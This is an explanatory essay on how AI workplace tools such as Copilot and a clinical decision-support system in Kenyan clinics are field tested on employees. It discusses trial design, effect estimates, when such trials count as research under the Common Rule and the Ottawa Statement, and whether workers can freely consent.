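# Worker consent and observer effects in field tests of AI at work

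## How AI is field tested on workers

A field trial of artificial intelligence at work tests an AI system on people doing their real jobs. Usually some workers get the system, others work without it, and whoever runs the trial compares the two groups. Employers run these trials to decide whether a tool is worth paying for. Software vendors and academic economists run them too, often with an employer as host. In January 2026 about half of American workers reported using AI, according to *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of how more than twenty companies have experimented with it.

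The main alternative to a field trial is a laboratory experiment, in which people work through a set task. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, point out that laboratory participants concentrate on one task with a tool that suits it, while people at work have to find out for themselves which parts of the job the tool helps with. A field trial captures that process, but its participants are employees, who may not feel able to refuse a request from their employer. This puts in doubt their informed consent, which is agreement given before a trial by someone who understands it and can refuse or leave without penalty. Employees may also work differently because they know somebody is studying them, which researchers call observer reactivity.

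### Treatment and control

Suppose an insurer with 400 claims handlers is considering an AI assistant that reads a claim file and drafts a decision, which the handler can accept, edit or discard. Without AI, a handler settles 20 claims a day on average, with a standard deviation of 6. If output follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of handlers settle between 14 and 26 claims a day.

The insurer randomly assigns half of the handlers to a treatment group, which gets the assistant, and the other half to a control group, which works without it. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in skill, experience and everything else, and a storm would affect both. If the insurer instead gave everyone the assistant and compared this month with last month, a storm last month could make the assistant look more helpful than it is, because it would have brought more difficult property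 claims. Comparing volunteers who use the assistant with everyone else could also mislead, since the volunteers may be faster or keener to begin with.

The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the effect of the assistant, with some error from random assignment. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 6 claims a day, the standard error of the difference is 6 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.6 claims a day. If the treatment group averages 22 claims and the control group 20, the estimated gain is 2 claims a day, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 3.2. A true gain of half a claim a day would probably be too small to detect in a test of this size.

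### Who runs the trial and what they randomise

Employers run many of the trials themselves. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three trials of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials in the ordinary course of business, to decide whether and how widely to adopt the tool, and shared the data with the researchers. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it was testing its own product. Governments also run trials on their own staff. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 British government employees in the last three months of 2024.

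Outside researchers need an employer's cooperation but choose their own research questions. A team from Georgetown and Oxford registered a field experiment, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, to run from July 2026 to February 2027. The team plans to compare people working alone and in teams, each with and without AI, to see how the tool changes the way people deal with colleagues and supervisors.

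Field tests can randomise individual workers or whole teams. Accenture randomised individuals, putting 61.3% of its 320 developers into the treatment group. Microsoft randomised 616 developers individually and another 1,130 by team, with about six people to a team. Randomising whole teams is a sensible precaution where workers help each other. If a claims handler with an AI assistant passes useful drafts to a colleague without one, the colleague's output rises too and the measured gain shrinks. But randomising by team makes the estimate less precise, because teammates tend to resemble each other, so 200 handlers in 20 teams provide less information than 200 handlers randomised individually.

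The electronics manufacturer randomised the start date, inviting some teams six weeks before others. All 3,054 of its developers eventually got an invitation. It is easier to persuade managers to accept this design because nobody is permanently excluded, but it gives a clean comparison only while the later teams are waiting.

An employer can also randomise the work. Our insurer could toss a coin for each claim, so that every handler settles some claims with the assistant and some without it on the same day. This keeps differences between fast and slow handlers out of the comparison, but it also reminds handlers of the experiment with every claim.

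As AI spreads, it gets harder to find a control group without it. Microsoft had to end its developer trial early, in April 2023, because people in the control group had heard of AI coding tools and were asking for access. One response is to give everybody the tool and randomise how they use it. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports such a trial with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Microsoft Copilot. Some pairs followed a structured routine for using it together, while the others worked however they liked.

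### What the trial records, and for whom

In software, most of the records already exist. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which are finished pieces of code that a developer submits for review, and smaller steps leading up to them. They could also see how many of Copilot's suggestions each developer received and accepted.

The choice of measure can change what a field test finds. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment in customer service at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, tested an assistant much like the insurer's, with suggestions that agents could adopt, modify or ignore. Service got faster and customers gave higher ratings, but the rate of customer retrials, the study's objective measure of quality, hardly changed. An insurer that counted only claims per day could miss a rise in wrong decisions.

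Other trials rely on workers' own reports. Britain's Department for Business and Trade (DBT, 2025) gave 1,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot for three months and used a diary study as its main method, along with interviews and observed tasks. Civil Service World's *Copilot*, a news story on the results, quotes the department's conclusion that it "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity", even though many participants had noticed savings in their own work. A diary is better at recording time saved on a task than an increase in weekly output.

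Who sees the data from a field test depends on the arrangement. Maastricht University's labour-market research centre, ROA, is studying a Copilot rollout at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. In ROA's *Information sheet ai:conomics*, the researchers promise employees that taking part is voluntary, that AUMOVIO will never see an individual's survey answers and that nobody will use the study's data to assess individual performance. The survey answers go to the university under a pseudonymous email address. But the researchers may also receive figures on Copilot use and job performance from AUMOVIO, so the promise of secrecy covers only the data that the employer did not already hold. Employees who want to exercise data rights, such as erasure, have to go through a contact at the company, who forwards their pseudonymous address to the university.

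In its trial of GitHub Copilot, Accenture asked line managers to encourage their teams to use the tool. Cui and colleagues suggest that some developers may have adopted it mainly to satisfy their managers.

After a field test, the employer usually decides whether to keep the tool and how many people to buy it for. In all three developer trials, the control group got access once the comparison was over. Workers can still feel that more is at stake. Accenture started an earlier trial in April 2023 and abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees that same month, including 42% of the developers taking part. The layoffs fell evenly on the treatment and control groups, so there is no sign that the trial affected who was laid off, but developers could not have known this when deciding whether to join.

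### The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial

Microsoft's trial of its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, combines these elements on a large scale. Copilot adds a text-generating model to the company's email, meeting and document programs, where it can summarise a thread or draft a reply. The trial ran from September 2023 to October 2024 and tested an early version of the tool on beginners, so its results are a poor guide to what assistants do now. The design is still a good example of how such field tests work.

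Dillon and colleagues analysed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms. At the time, a firm could buy at most 300 Copilot licences, and those that joined agreed to assign at least 50 of them at random among at least twice as many workers. This limit made random assignment easier to defend, since most employees would have gone without Copilot anyway.

Each firm chose its own pool, some from a single department and others from many parts of the company. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper written when the count stood at 56 firms, reports that most firms left out their highest-priority workers because anyone who entered had only a 50% chance of a licence. The later paper also raises the opposite possibility, that firms picked people who were likely to be enthusiastic. The lottery makes comparisons within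 the pool fair, but it doesn't make the pool resemble the rest of the workforce.

The firms also handled all communication with participants, including getting any necessary consent. Workers therefore heard about the trial from their own employer, and each firm could describe it differently.

The data came from telemetry, the usage signals that Microsoft's products collect anyway. For each firm, the researchers used data from 5 May 2023, at least four months before any firm gave out licences, until at most 24 weeks after that firm did so. The earlier months let them compare each worker with that worker's own past, which removes much of the noise from some people getting more email than others.

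The logs covered both the treatment and control groups and recorded actions and times, but no content. To measure time spent on email, for example, the researchers counted a session as starting when a worker opened a message and ending after 15 minutes without another. They used the same data to identify email time outside working hours, meetings that a worker joined late or left early, and each worker's closest colleagues. Even without content, this gave a fairly intimate picture of workers, though the researchers analysed only aggregate patterns. Three of the main paper's four authors worked for Microsoft, which reviewed the paper for privacy concerns but left the results to them.

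### Being offered the tool and using it

The firms gave workers Copilot licences but did not require them to use it for particular tasks, and about 10% of those who got a licence never opened it. On average, workers with a licence used Copilot in 41% of the weeks, but the average was 6.3% at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their previous work patterns did.

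This leaves two effects to estimate. The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who was not. Those offered it spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, from a starting average of 11.7. This is the relevant figure for a firm that wants to predict the effect of handing out licences. For workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimated a saving of 3.6 hours a week, or 31%.

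They could not get the larger figure by comparing regular users with the control group, because regular users had chosen themselves. Instead they scaled up the effect of the offer, using a method that comes down to one division:

effect on regular users = effect of the offer ÷ (share of regular users in the treatment group − share in the control group)

The unrounded estimates are 1.29 and 3.56 hours, which implies that the offer turned about 36 in every 100 workers into regular users. The calculation attributes the entire saving to those 36, so it is right only if the offer changed nothing for the other 64. That seems doubtful, because someone who opened Copilot in a third of the weeks presumably saved some time too. If so, 3.6 hours is too high. It would also be too high if some people with a licence improved their email habits because they knew the company was monitoring how well the new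 tool worked.

Low take-up can hide an effect almost completely. In Microsoft's developer trial, 8.5% of the treatment group signed up for GitHub Copilot in the first two weeks, and the figure reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails the following February. Over the first 29 weeks, the offer raised completed pull requests by 3.9%, with a standard error of 3.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Cui and colleagues got a clearer result only by pooling the three trials and giving more weight to the periods when the groups differed most in their use of the tool. They estimated that users completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. Similarly, if the insurer's assistant adds 3 claims a day for handlers who use it, and 60% of the treatment group do, the group's average rises by only 1.8 claims a day.

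### What to tell the handlers

Before any of this starts, the insurer has to decide what to tell its staff. It can be open about the test, as in *Dear Diary* (2024), another workplace trial of GitHub Copilot, where every participant knew that there was a study and what it was about. The researchers recruited software engineers and obtained their consent before sorting them into groups. They asked the control group to avoid all generative AI coding tools for three weeks, and everyone kept a daily diary of their work and how productive they felt.

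When Microsoft tested GitHub Copilot on its developers, the treatment group got an email that introduced Copilot as a tool for raising productivity. The control group got no communication as part of the study, even when it later received access. Because nobody had told the control group about the trial, those developers could hardly change their behaviour in response to it, but they also could not decline to take part.

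The central conflict in workplace trials of AI is that telling workers about a trial may change what they do, while not telling them takes away their choice. If the insurer announces its trial, handlers in the control group might worry about what the assistant means for their jobs and each process one extra claim a day. A true gain of two claims a day would then look like a gain of one. If the insurer keeps quiet, it may measure the gain correctly, but the 400 people in the experiment will not have had the chance to refuse.

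## Which workplace trials count as research, and who their subjects are

Whether anyone outside the insurer has a say in what it tells its handlers depends largely on whether the trial counts as research. Researchers who study people usually have to submit their plans to an ethics committee before they start. The committee, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB), normally requires informed consent. An employer trying out new software usually doesn't need a committee's approval, even if it assigns the software by lottery and counts the claims each handler settles.

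### The definition in the Common Rule

In the United States, the Common Rule, a regulation on the protection of human subjects that many federal departments and agencies have adopted, defines what counts as research. The health department's version is Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46). It defines research as a systematic investigation, which can include testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

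Roughly, an investigation is systematic if it follows a plan for collecting and analysing data to answer a question. The insurer's trial easily qualifies. A manager who lets three handlers try the assistant and asks them over lunch how it went has probably not conducted an investigation.

Generalisable knowledge is harder to define. "This assistant saves our handlers time on our claims" is a local finding, while "Assistants of this kind help new handlers more than experienced ones" is a general one, and the same spreadsheet could support both. The word "designed" makes the purpose decisive, so an internal test that other firms happen to learn from was not research when the company ran it. Calling a test a pilot or a rollout doesn't settle whether it is research either, since service programmes can contain research under the rule's text, reproduced in Auburn University's *45 CFR 46.102 Definitions*.

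The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator conducting research obtains information, which the investigator can do by intervening or interacting with the person. FindLaw (2025) reproduces a parallel definition from federal purchasing rules, under which intervention includes manipulating someone's environment for research purposes. Installing an AI assistant in a claims handler's software would be an intervention if a researcher did it to study the effect. Interaction is any communication or personal contact, such as a survey.

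An investigator can also make someone a subject without contacting them, by using identifiable private information. Information is private if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public, or if it concerns behaviour that the person reasonably expects nobody to record. Handlers know that the insurer logs their claims, but they can expect it not to publish their individual error rates. Information is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is. Replacing names with codes usually prevents this, provided the researchers cannot get the key. But in a workforce of 400, a file with each handler's office, age and years of service might identify quite a few people without names.

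### Which firms and which tests it covers

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal department or agency conducts or sponsors, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, so it covers far fewer organisations than its definitions suggest. A private insurer that tests software on its own staff with its own money is outside the rule, however rigorous the test and whatever the insurer does with the results. The trial would come under the rule if the insurer took a federal research grant for it. Working with a university might also mean meeting the rule's requirements, because many American universities apply them to all research by their staff, whoever pays.

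Maryland law extends the federal requirements to research on people in the state, including privately funded research. The Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for experiments with the products it regulates. These could cover a diagnostic AI system but not a tool for drafting insurance decisions.

The Social Security Administration, which decides claims for public benefits, has adopted the Common Rule. If it tested an AI assistant on its claims staff to produce general findings, it would have to consider the rule, but a private insurer running the same trial would not.

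Even research within the rule's reach can be exempt from most of its requirements. Section 46.104 of the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018) sets out the exemptions, and four of them could bear on an office tool:

- Surveys and interviews are exempt if the answers cannot readily be traced to anyone, or if disclosing them would not expose people to legal liability or harm their finances, reputation or employability. An anonymous questionnaire about the assistant would qualify. A signed one in which a handler admits to approving drafts unread might need a limited committee review of how the researchers protect the answers.
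- "Benign behavioural interventions" are exempt if they are brief and harmless and adult subjects agree to them beforehand. An hour of processing sample claims with and without the assistant fits well. Three months of real claims does not, since the trial is not brief, the results could affect careers and most of the data would come from company logs.
- Secondary research on information that somebody collected for another purpose is exempt if, among other routes, the researchers record it without identities and do not contact the people concerned. This could cover an academic's analysis of old claims logs, but not the decision to give 200 handlers the assistant.
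- Federal agencies can exempt studies of their own public benefit and service programmes. The Social Security Administration might therefore escape most of the requirements after all.

An exempt study can still be research on human subjects. The exemption frees researchers from most of the rule's requirements, including the detailed ones for consent, but subjects of a benign behavioural intervention must still agree in advance.

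### Data with two purposes

Workplace trials are hard to classify under these definitions because the employer usually already has the data. *Informed Consent and Dual Purpose Research* (Ilgen and Bell, 2001) discusses data that serve both practice and science, such as measures of job performance. Employment agreements often give a firm the right to measure the quantity and quality of an employee's work, and the firm uses these measures to run the business. A psychologist might want the same measures to study how feedback changes performance.

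Ilgen and Bell thought that ethics committees and journals demanded consent too rigidly for research on archived data. The people who supplied the data many years ago may be impossible to find, and the risk to them may be negligible. The Common Rule lets an ethics committee waive consent, so that research can go ahead without asking the participants. But committees with heavy workloads fall back on standard procedures, and the threat of lawsuits makes a signed form attractive.

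To test whether ethics committees' views differed from other people's, the two psychologists asked committee members, personnel managers and job applicants to judge the same research protocol. Committee members were more likely than either other group to think the study needed informed consent, and less likely to think that obtaining it would interfere with work. The applicants' answers are more interesting than the managers', because personnel managers have an interest in avoiding paperwork. But the applicants were judging a plan on paper, and people looking for a job may not be the best judges of what employees would want.

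Ilgen and Bell also surveyed every first author who had published a study in an employing organisation in either of two journals in 1997 and 1998. Forty-four percent said that they had not submitted their plans to an ethics committee before doing the research. Ilgen and Bell disapproved, but they read the figure as a warning that researchers ignore rules they do not find credible. The 44% may include authors who broke no rule, since those working for a consultancy or a private employer may have had no committee to go to and no legal duty to find one. The survey is also a quarter of a century old, so it is better evidence of how loosely review fitted workplace research at the time than of what researchers do now.

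Many AI trials rely on data of this kind, as the Copilot trials did with usage signals and code submissions. But Ilgen and Bell's argument is strongest when researchers only read the records and don't change the work. A randomised trial also decides who gets the AI system. An employment agreement that lets the insurer count claims gives it good grounds to reuse the counts, but that permission doesn't cover assigning the AI system at random.

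### Whom Penda Health asked

Trials get more complicated when staff use an AI tool and researchers measure its effect on clients. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, ran one in early 2025. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete an internship and then treat people without a doctor present. Penda built AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool reads the officer's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red warning before they can continue, but they decide how to respond.

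*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. From 30 January to 18 April, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics, with 57 people in the treatment group and 49 in the control group. Independent physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing which group had written them. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the treatment group. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

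The paper describes this as a quality improvement study, and a Kenyan ethics committee approved it. Patients had signed Penda's general consent form, which allows research on data without their names. The committee required no further signature because patients received the care that the rollout would have given them anyway, the data were routine and the researchers saw no identifying details. These reasons all concern patients. The paper's account of the study's ethics mentions written consent from the officers only for an anonymous survey at the end, on the grounds that Penda does not ordinarily do such surveys. It does not mention asking them to consent to the random assignment or to the use of their notes.

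Yet the trial changed the clinical officers' work. Penda tracked how often each officer in the treatment group left a red warning unresolved, told them how they ranked against their peers and sent coaches to those who needed help. Many were surprised by their ranking. The tool also ran silently for the control group, logging the warnings it would have shown them. The managers' campaign may well have mattered as much as the software, since the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, before the campaign began, and 13% afterwards. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one officer, Vyonne Njeri, praised the tool as "like having a superior" who comments on her work.

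The researchers left out the visits without general consent, about 22% of those otherwise eligible. But the tool was designed to review every visit by an officer who had it, so not signing the form presumably kept a patient's data out of the study but did not stop the AI from reviewing the visit.

Four days after this rollout ended, a different team began a trial of almost the same tool at Penda's clinics. The nonprofit PATH sponsored the trial and the Gates Foundation funded it. The researchers randomised 103 officers and enrolled 9,691 patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). This time, they obtained written informed consent from officers before enrolling them and from patients before each consultation. They excluded 322 patients who declined and 570 visits because the officer had not consented. Treatment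 failure rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

The officers' job and the AI system had hardly changed between the two studies. The main difference was that the first evaluated a clinic's own rollout, while the second was a registered clinical trial. The later trial also weakens the excuse that asking busy clinicians for consent is impractical, at least in a study of about a hundred of them.

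### Are the staff subjects?

Both Penda studies were cluster randomised trials, in which researchers randomise groups and then measure individuals. Each officer's patients formed a cluster. The insurer's trial would also be one if it randomised handlers and measured how quickly or accurately their customers' claims were settled. The main ethical guidance for such trials is the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012), which a panel of 19 experts agreed on without dissent. It was written for health research and has no legal force of its own, but *Ottawa Statement on the ethical design and conduct of cluster randomised trials* (Taljaard, Weijer and colleagues, 2013), a short version for practitioners, suggests it as a starting point for other sectors.

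Under the Ottawa Statement, a person is a research participant if at least one of these holds:

1. The person is the intended recipient of the experimental or control intervention.
2. The trial directly manipulates the person's environment.
3. An investigator interacts with the person to collect data about them.
4. An investigator obtains identifiable private information about the person in order to collect data about them.

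Penda's officers meet the first test because the warnings were meant for them. The Statement treats both groups alike, so officers in the control group count too. Researchers therefore need informed consent from both groups unless a committee waives it. The consent conversation should cover risks to the officers' careers, such as the discovery of incompetence. Managers can permit a trial on their premises, but they cannot consent for their staff.

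Patients, unlike officers, do not count as participants on these criteria, because an officer who gets advice from a tool still has to act in the patient's interest. Supplying anonymised data does not make patients participants either. By this reasoning, the OpenAI-funded study recorded consent from the patients, who needed it less than the officers did. That seems a little too quick for AI advice, because the argument depends on the officer's ability to overrule the tool, and a rushed clinician may not catch some of its errors. In the later trial, reviewers rated the advice behind 42 of 1,000 red warnings as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

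It is less clear whether the officers were human subjects under the Common Rule, which did not govern the OpenAI-funded study but has definitions that make a useful comparison. Penda said that it rolled out the tool to improve its own services, so the manipulation was arguably not "for research purposes", and the researchers received the notes without the officers' identities. On that reading, the officers were not human subjects, even though they received the warnings. The Ottawa Statement avoids this result. It accepts that an initiative meant solely to improve local services is generally not research, but it treats a cluster randomised trial of such an initiative as research because the design aims at general knowledge.

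### The dispute over health workers

Rieke van der Graaf, a Dutch research ethicist, and colleagues have disputed the Ottawa Statement's treatment of staff since 2015. They accepted that health workers can be research participants, but argued that their moral status differs from that of ordinary participants because they have a duty to improve care. For that reason, they argued, health workers should not find it easy to decline or withdraw from a trial that aims to improve care. In *The moral and legal status of Health Care Workers in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2019), van der Graaf and colleagues doubted whether research ethics guidance should protect health workers at all. They argued that professional codes of conduct primarily protect these workers' interests, and that extending the research rules to them would create an enormous burden for investigators and committees.

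Charles Weijer and Monica Taljaard, who led the work on the Ottawa Statement, replied that everybody has a right not to be experimented on without informed consent, including employees whose duties match the research. Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues (2025), in *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement*, quote Weijer and Taljaard's warning that the opposing view "ignores the harms that may accrue to employees in research". These harms include exposure of substandard performance and damage to reputation.

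Weijer and Taljaard have the stronger argument. Professional codes exist mainly to protect patients from bad clinicians and do little to protect a clinician from an employer who has just seen their error rate. Clinicians do have a duty to improve care, but it is a duty to use what works, and a trial is run because nobody yet knows whether the tool works. The burden of seeking consent is a stronger objection in a study of thousands of staff across dozens of hospitals, but a waiver is available for low-risk trials that would otherwise be infeasible.

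Even if van der Graaf's argument is right, it may not apply to offices. A nurse may owe patients some cooperation with research into safer care, but it is hard to see why a claims handler would owe an insurer the same help in testing whether a drafting tool is worth the licence fee.

The status of professionals remains disputed. Goldstein and colleagues reviewed 53 publications that engaged with the Ottawa Statement and listed this question among 24 gaps that a planned update should address. They also cite a distinction by Mtande and colleagues that is useful for AI. Health workers are participants if they are the intended recipients of an intervention, but not if they merely deliver it. If the insurer's assistant drafts decisions for handlers, the handlers are recipients. If a chatbot settles claims with customers and handlers only switch it on, the handlers are closer to deliverers, and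 the customers become the participants. Many AI systems fall in between, and a software update could move a handler from one role to the other.

### Three versions of the insurer's trial

Suppose first that the insurer runs its trial only to decide whether to buy the assistant, and does not share the results outside the company. The trial is systematic but does not aim to produce generalizable knowledge, so it is not research under the Common Rule, which would not apply to a privately funded insurer anyway. It is probably not research under the Ottawa Statement either, because its only aim is to improve local service. Nobody has to consult an ethics committee. The handlers depend on employment law, data protection law and, in Europe, the AI Act for protection. They may be more exposed than in a published study, because no research protocol stops their managers from looking up who was slowest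 without the assistant.

Suppose the same trial produces a striking result, and a year later the insurer's chief economist writes it up for a journal. Publication does not retroactively make the trial research, because the Common Rule's definition depends on what the trial was designed to do. Under federal guidance on quality improvement, an intention to publish is likewise not enough on its own to make a project research. The new analysis may well be research, however. If a university economist does it using records without identities, it may be exempt or may involve no human subjects at all. If the records include names, the handlers become subjects of the analysis, a year too late to ask for their consent to the trial. A journal may also require consent where the law does not. Ilgen and Bell quoted the 1999 instructions of *Psychological Science*, which required authors to state that they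 had obtained informed consent.

This leaves a loophole, because a firm could call its trial internal and decide to use the results for research after seeing them. An outsider cannot know what the insurer intended, but can look at the trial plan. If the plan includes a personality questionnaire that has no bearing on the purchase, or if an academic chose the outcome measures, the trial was probably meant partly as research from the start.

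In the third version, the insurer designs the trial with a university to learn how AI changes claims work in general, which makes it research. The handlers are human subjects because the researchers manipulate their working environment to study them, and the university's ethics committee will normally expect to review the plan. The customers are also subjects if the researchers read identifiable claim files. The insurer might object that it was going to introduce the assistant anyway, so the committee should review only the analysis.

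Watson and colleagues make the same argument about government health programmes. They say a programme would go ahead with or without the researchers, so review should cover only what the researchers do. Weijer and Taljaard answer that governments do not normally introduce programmes by randomising provinces or hospitals, and that researchers who help them do so have changed what happens to people. For the insurer, much depends on whether it would have held the lottery without the university. If it already planned to split the 400 handlers at random, the university has a fair case that it only studied the result. If it planned to give everybody the assistant in March, 200 people are working without the assistant because of the research.

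## Whether a worker can freely refuse the employer's trial

If the insurer designs its trial with a university, the university's ethics committee will probably want the handlers' informed consent. Getting signatures should be easy, but no one will be able to tell from the forms which handlers signed because they wanted to try the assistant and which signed because they didn't want to be the one who refused the boss.

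### What makes consent valid

American research ethics takes its account of consent from the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. Congress had set up the commission after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It listed the freedom to withdraw as something researchers must tell people about, but in a trial lasting months this freedom should be a separate condition of consent, because a handler may learn more about the assistant from a week of using it than from any form.

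The commission's standard for information was what a reasonable volunteer would want to know. A claims handler would surely want to know whether the insurer will use the results to decide how many handlers it needs, so a consent form that describes every data field but omits this does not meet the standard.

Handlers can also read a full account and misunderstand it. Chowdhary, Kawakami and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, ran six focus groups with 15 people to find out why consent to monitoring at work goes wrong. One participant with experience as a union organiser said that workers know about HIPAA, the American health privacy law, but wrongly think it applies to their employer. Another noticed that the tick boxes on a sample consent form came before the explanation of the data analysis.

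One participant compared consent to a front door that people pass through once, with no clear way to go back and revise what they agreed to. When withdrawing, one of the insurer's handlers might want the assistant switched off, while another might want to keep it but stop the researchers from using their data.

Chowdhary and colleagues asked the groups to judge consent by five criteria that Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health organisation, uses for sex: freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Most of these overlap with the Belmont conditions. "Specific" is a useful addition, because a handler who agrees to try the assistant has not agreed to let its vendor read their corrections. "Enthusiastic" is too strict a criterion for an office software trial. Two participants said that they often trade their data for a service without any enthusiasm, and a handler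 who signs up in the same way can still have consented.

### Coercion and undue influence

Most problems with consent at work concern whether it is voluntary. The Belmont Report defines coercion as a deliberate threat of harm to get someone to comply, and undue influence as the use of an excessive or improper reward, or some other improper approach, for the same purpose. It also warns about people in authority urging a course of action, especially where they could impose sanctions. A manager can therefore exert undue influence without offering anything.

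| What the employer does | What it is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A team leader tells handlers that anyone who declines will lose their preferred shifts | Coercion | The threat takes away something they would otherwise keep |
| A team leader asks each handler to join during the annual pay review | Undue influence | Nobody makes a threat, but the handler is answering the person who sets their pay |
| The insurer offers a month's salary for joining | Undue influence if the trial carries a serious risk, otherwise generous pay | A large sum can lead people to ignore a risk they would normally refuse |
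| The insurer offers a small voucher for each survey | Neither | The voucher pays for time and trouble |
| Only participants can get the assistant | Neither, at first | Nobody had a claim to the tool before, but that changes if the insurer sets targets that handlers can meet only by using it |

An employer can combine a threat with an apparent reward. In July 2026, 26 current and former Meta employees sued the company over its layoffs. Human Resources Director's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* reports one employee's allegation that a manager warned him that applying for leave "will definitely" lead to dismissal. The manager then allegedly offered him a favourable performance letter if he dropped the application, called this a "win-win" and refused to put the threat in writing. If that happened, the offer was part of the threat, because the employee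 was entitled to apply for leave and keep his job.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue that no worker's agreement to the employer's trial is valid, even if every manager behaves well:

1. Consent to a trial is valid only if the person can refuse without penalty.
2. The employer controls pay, promotion and dismissal, and so can penalise a worker who refuses.
3. Workers cannot verify an employer's promise not to retaliate.
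4. Therefore workers' consent to their employer's trial is not valid.

The requirement that workers can refuse without penalty needs more precise wording. A handler who declines may miss out on the assistant or feel awkward when colleagues discuss it, but neither is a penalty in the relevant sense. The Common Rule is more careful, requiring researchers to tell people that refusing involves no penalty or loss of benefits to which they are otherwise entitled.

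A worker's beliefs also matter. Suppose the insurer would never punish a refusal, but handlers who remember last year's redundancies are sure that it would. If they sign out of fear, their consent is not free, even though the insurer means well. So a worker must be able to refuse without penalty and must also have good reason to believe this. Adding the second condition strengthens the sceptic's argument, which otherwise depends on inferring what the employer will do from what workers cannot verify.

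Employers control careers, but the amount of control varies a lot. One of Chowdhary and colleagues' participants said that it comes down to "your ability to make a living". Another would worry less about sharing data with a nonprofit that provided few benefits, because there would be less to lose. Workers on employer-sponsored visas have the most to lose. When four of the Meta employees raised this, the judge distinguished it from lost pay or health insurance, which a later award could make up for. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* quotes the order: "Loss of immigration is different." These four would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Two colleagues given the same consent form may therefore not be equally free to refuse.

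An employer can use its control over careers against workers who refuse only if it can find out who they are. Suppose 60 of the insurer's 400 handlers decline on a university website, and the university randomly assigns the other 340. When the trial starts, the 170 handlers in the control group and the 60 who declined all work without the assistant. A manager who sees one of these 230 handlers working without it knows only that there is a 26% chance they refused. The sceptic's argument is weakest here, but the protection is imperfect. A handler who drops out of the treatment group later loses the assistant, and everyone nearby may notice. One focus group participant also doubted that a worker could know what else the company had installed on a work laptop. Even if the data were perfectly secure, the employer might see who had clicked on the app.

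Retaliation is very hard for workers to detect. Suppose the insurer promotes 10% of its handlers each year, but only two of the 60 who refused, when about six would be expected. If refusing made no difference, the insurer would promote two or fewer of them by chance about one time in twenty. So a two-thirds cut in the refusers' prospects would barely show up in a careful statistical test, and only the insurer would have the records to run one. A handler who missed out on promotion would have no way to tell why.

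An employer can keep its promise not to punish refusers and still penalise them by accident. According to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*, the Meta employees allege that the company's scoring drew on dashboards of AI use, along with other measures that people on protected leave cannot build up. Meta denies that it chose people for layoffs this way. But if the insurer ever rated handlers by how much they used AI, those who had declined the trial would start with a low score, even if no manager had decided to punish them.

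Workers can have good reason to believe an employer's promise not to punish refusal, even if they cannot check it. Patients often trust doctors in the same way, and some employers have earned that trust by not punishing workers who refused earlier trials. The sceptic's conclusion that workers cannot freely refuse is therefore too sweeping. Consent is doubtful when the employer can see who refuses and workers have reason to fear the consequences, and stating on the form that participation is voluntary does not change that. When neither condition holds, I see no reason to dismiss a worker's consent.

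### Objections and replies

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer would have denied that the insurer coerces anyone merely by asking. On his account in *Coercion* (1987), one person coerces another by making a wrongful proposal that leaves them no reasonable alternative. A threat is a proposal to make someone who refuses worse off than they would otherwise be or have a right to be. A patient who must choose between surgery and death has no reasonable alternative, but the surgeon who offers the operation does not coerce them. Likewise, an insurer that does not intend to punish refusal makes no threat, however nervous its handlers are.

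Wertheimer's account of coercion is convincing, but it doesn't show that the consent is valid, since undue influence can invalidate consent without a threat. In the focus groups, some participants thought workers might agree because they didn't want to disappoint a manager or damage the relationship. Others described consent at work as tacit or expected. Chowdhary and colleagues proposed a "boundary-setting conversation", in which a worker could raise concerns with a manager and a developer before deciding. Participants feared that it would be another attempt to make them agree, and one said it would mean "outing yourself as someone with concerns".

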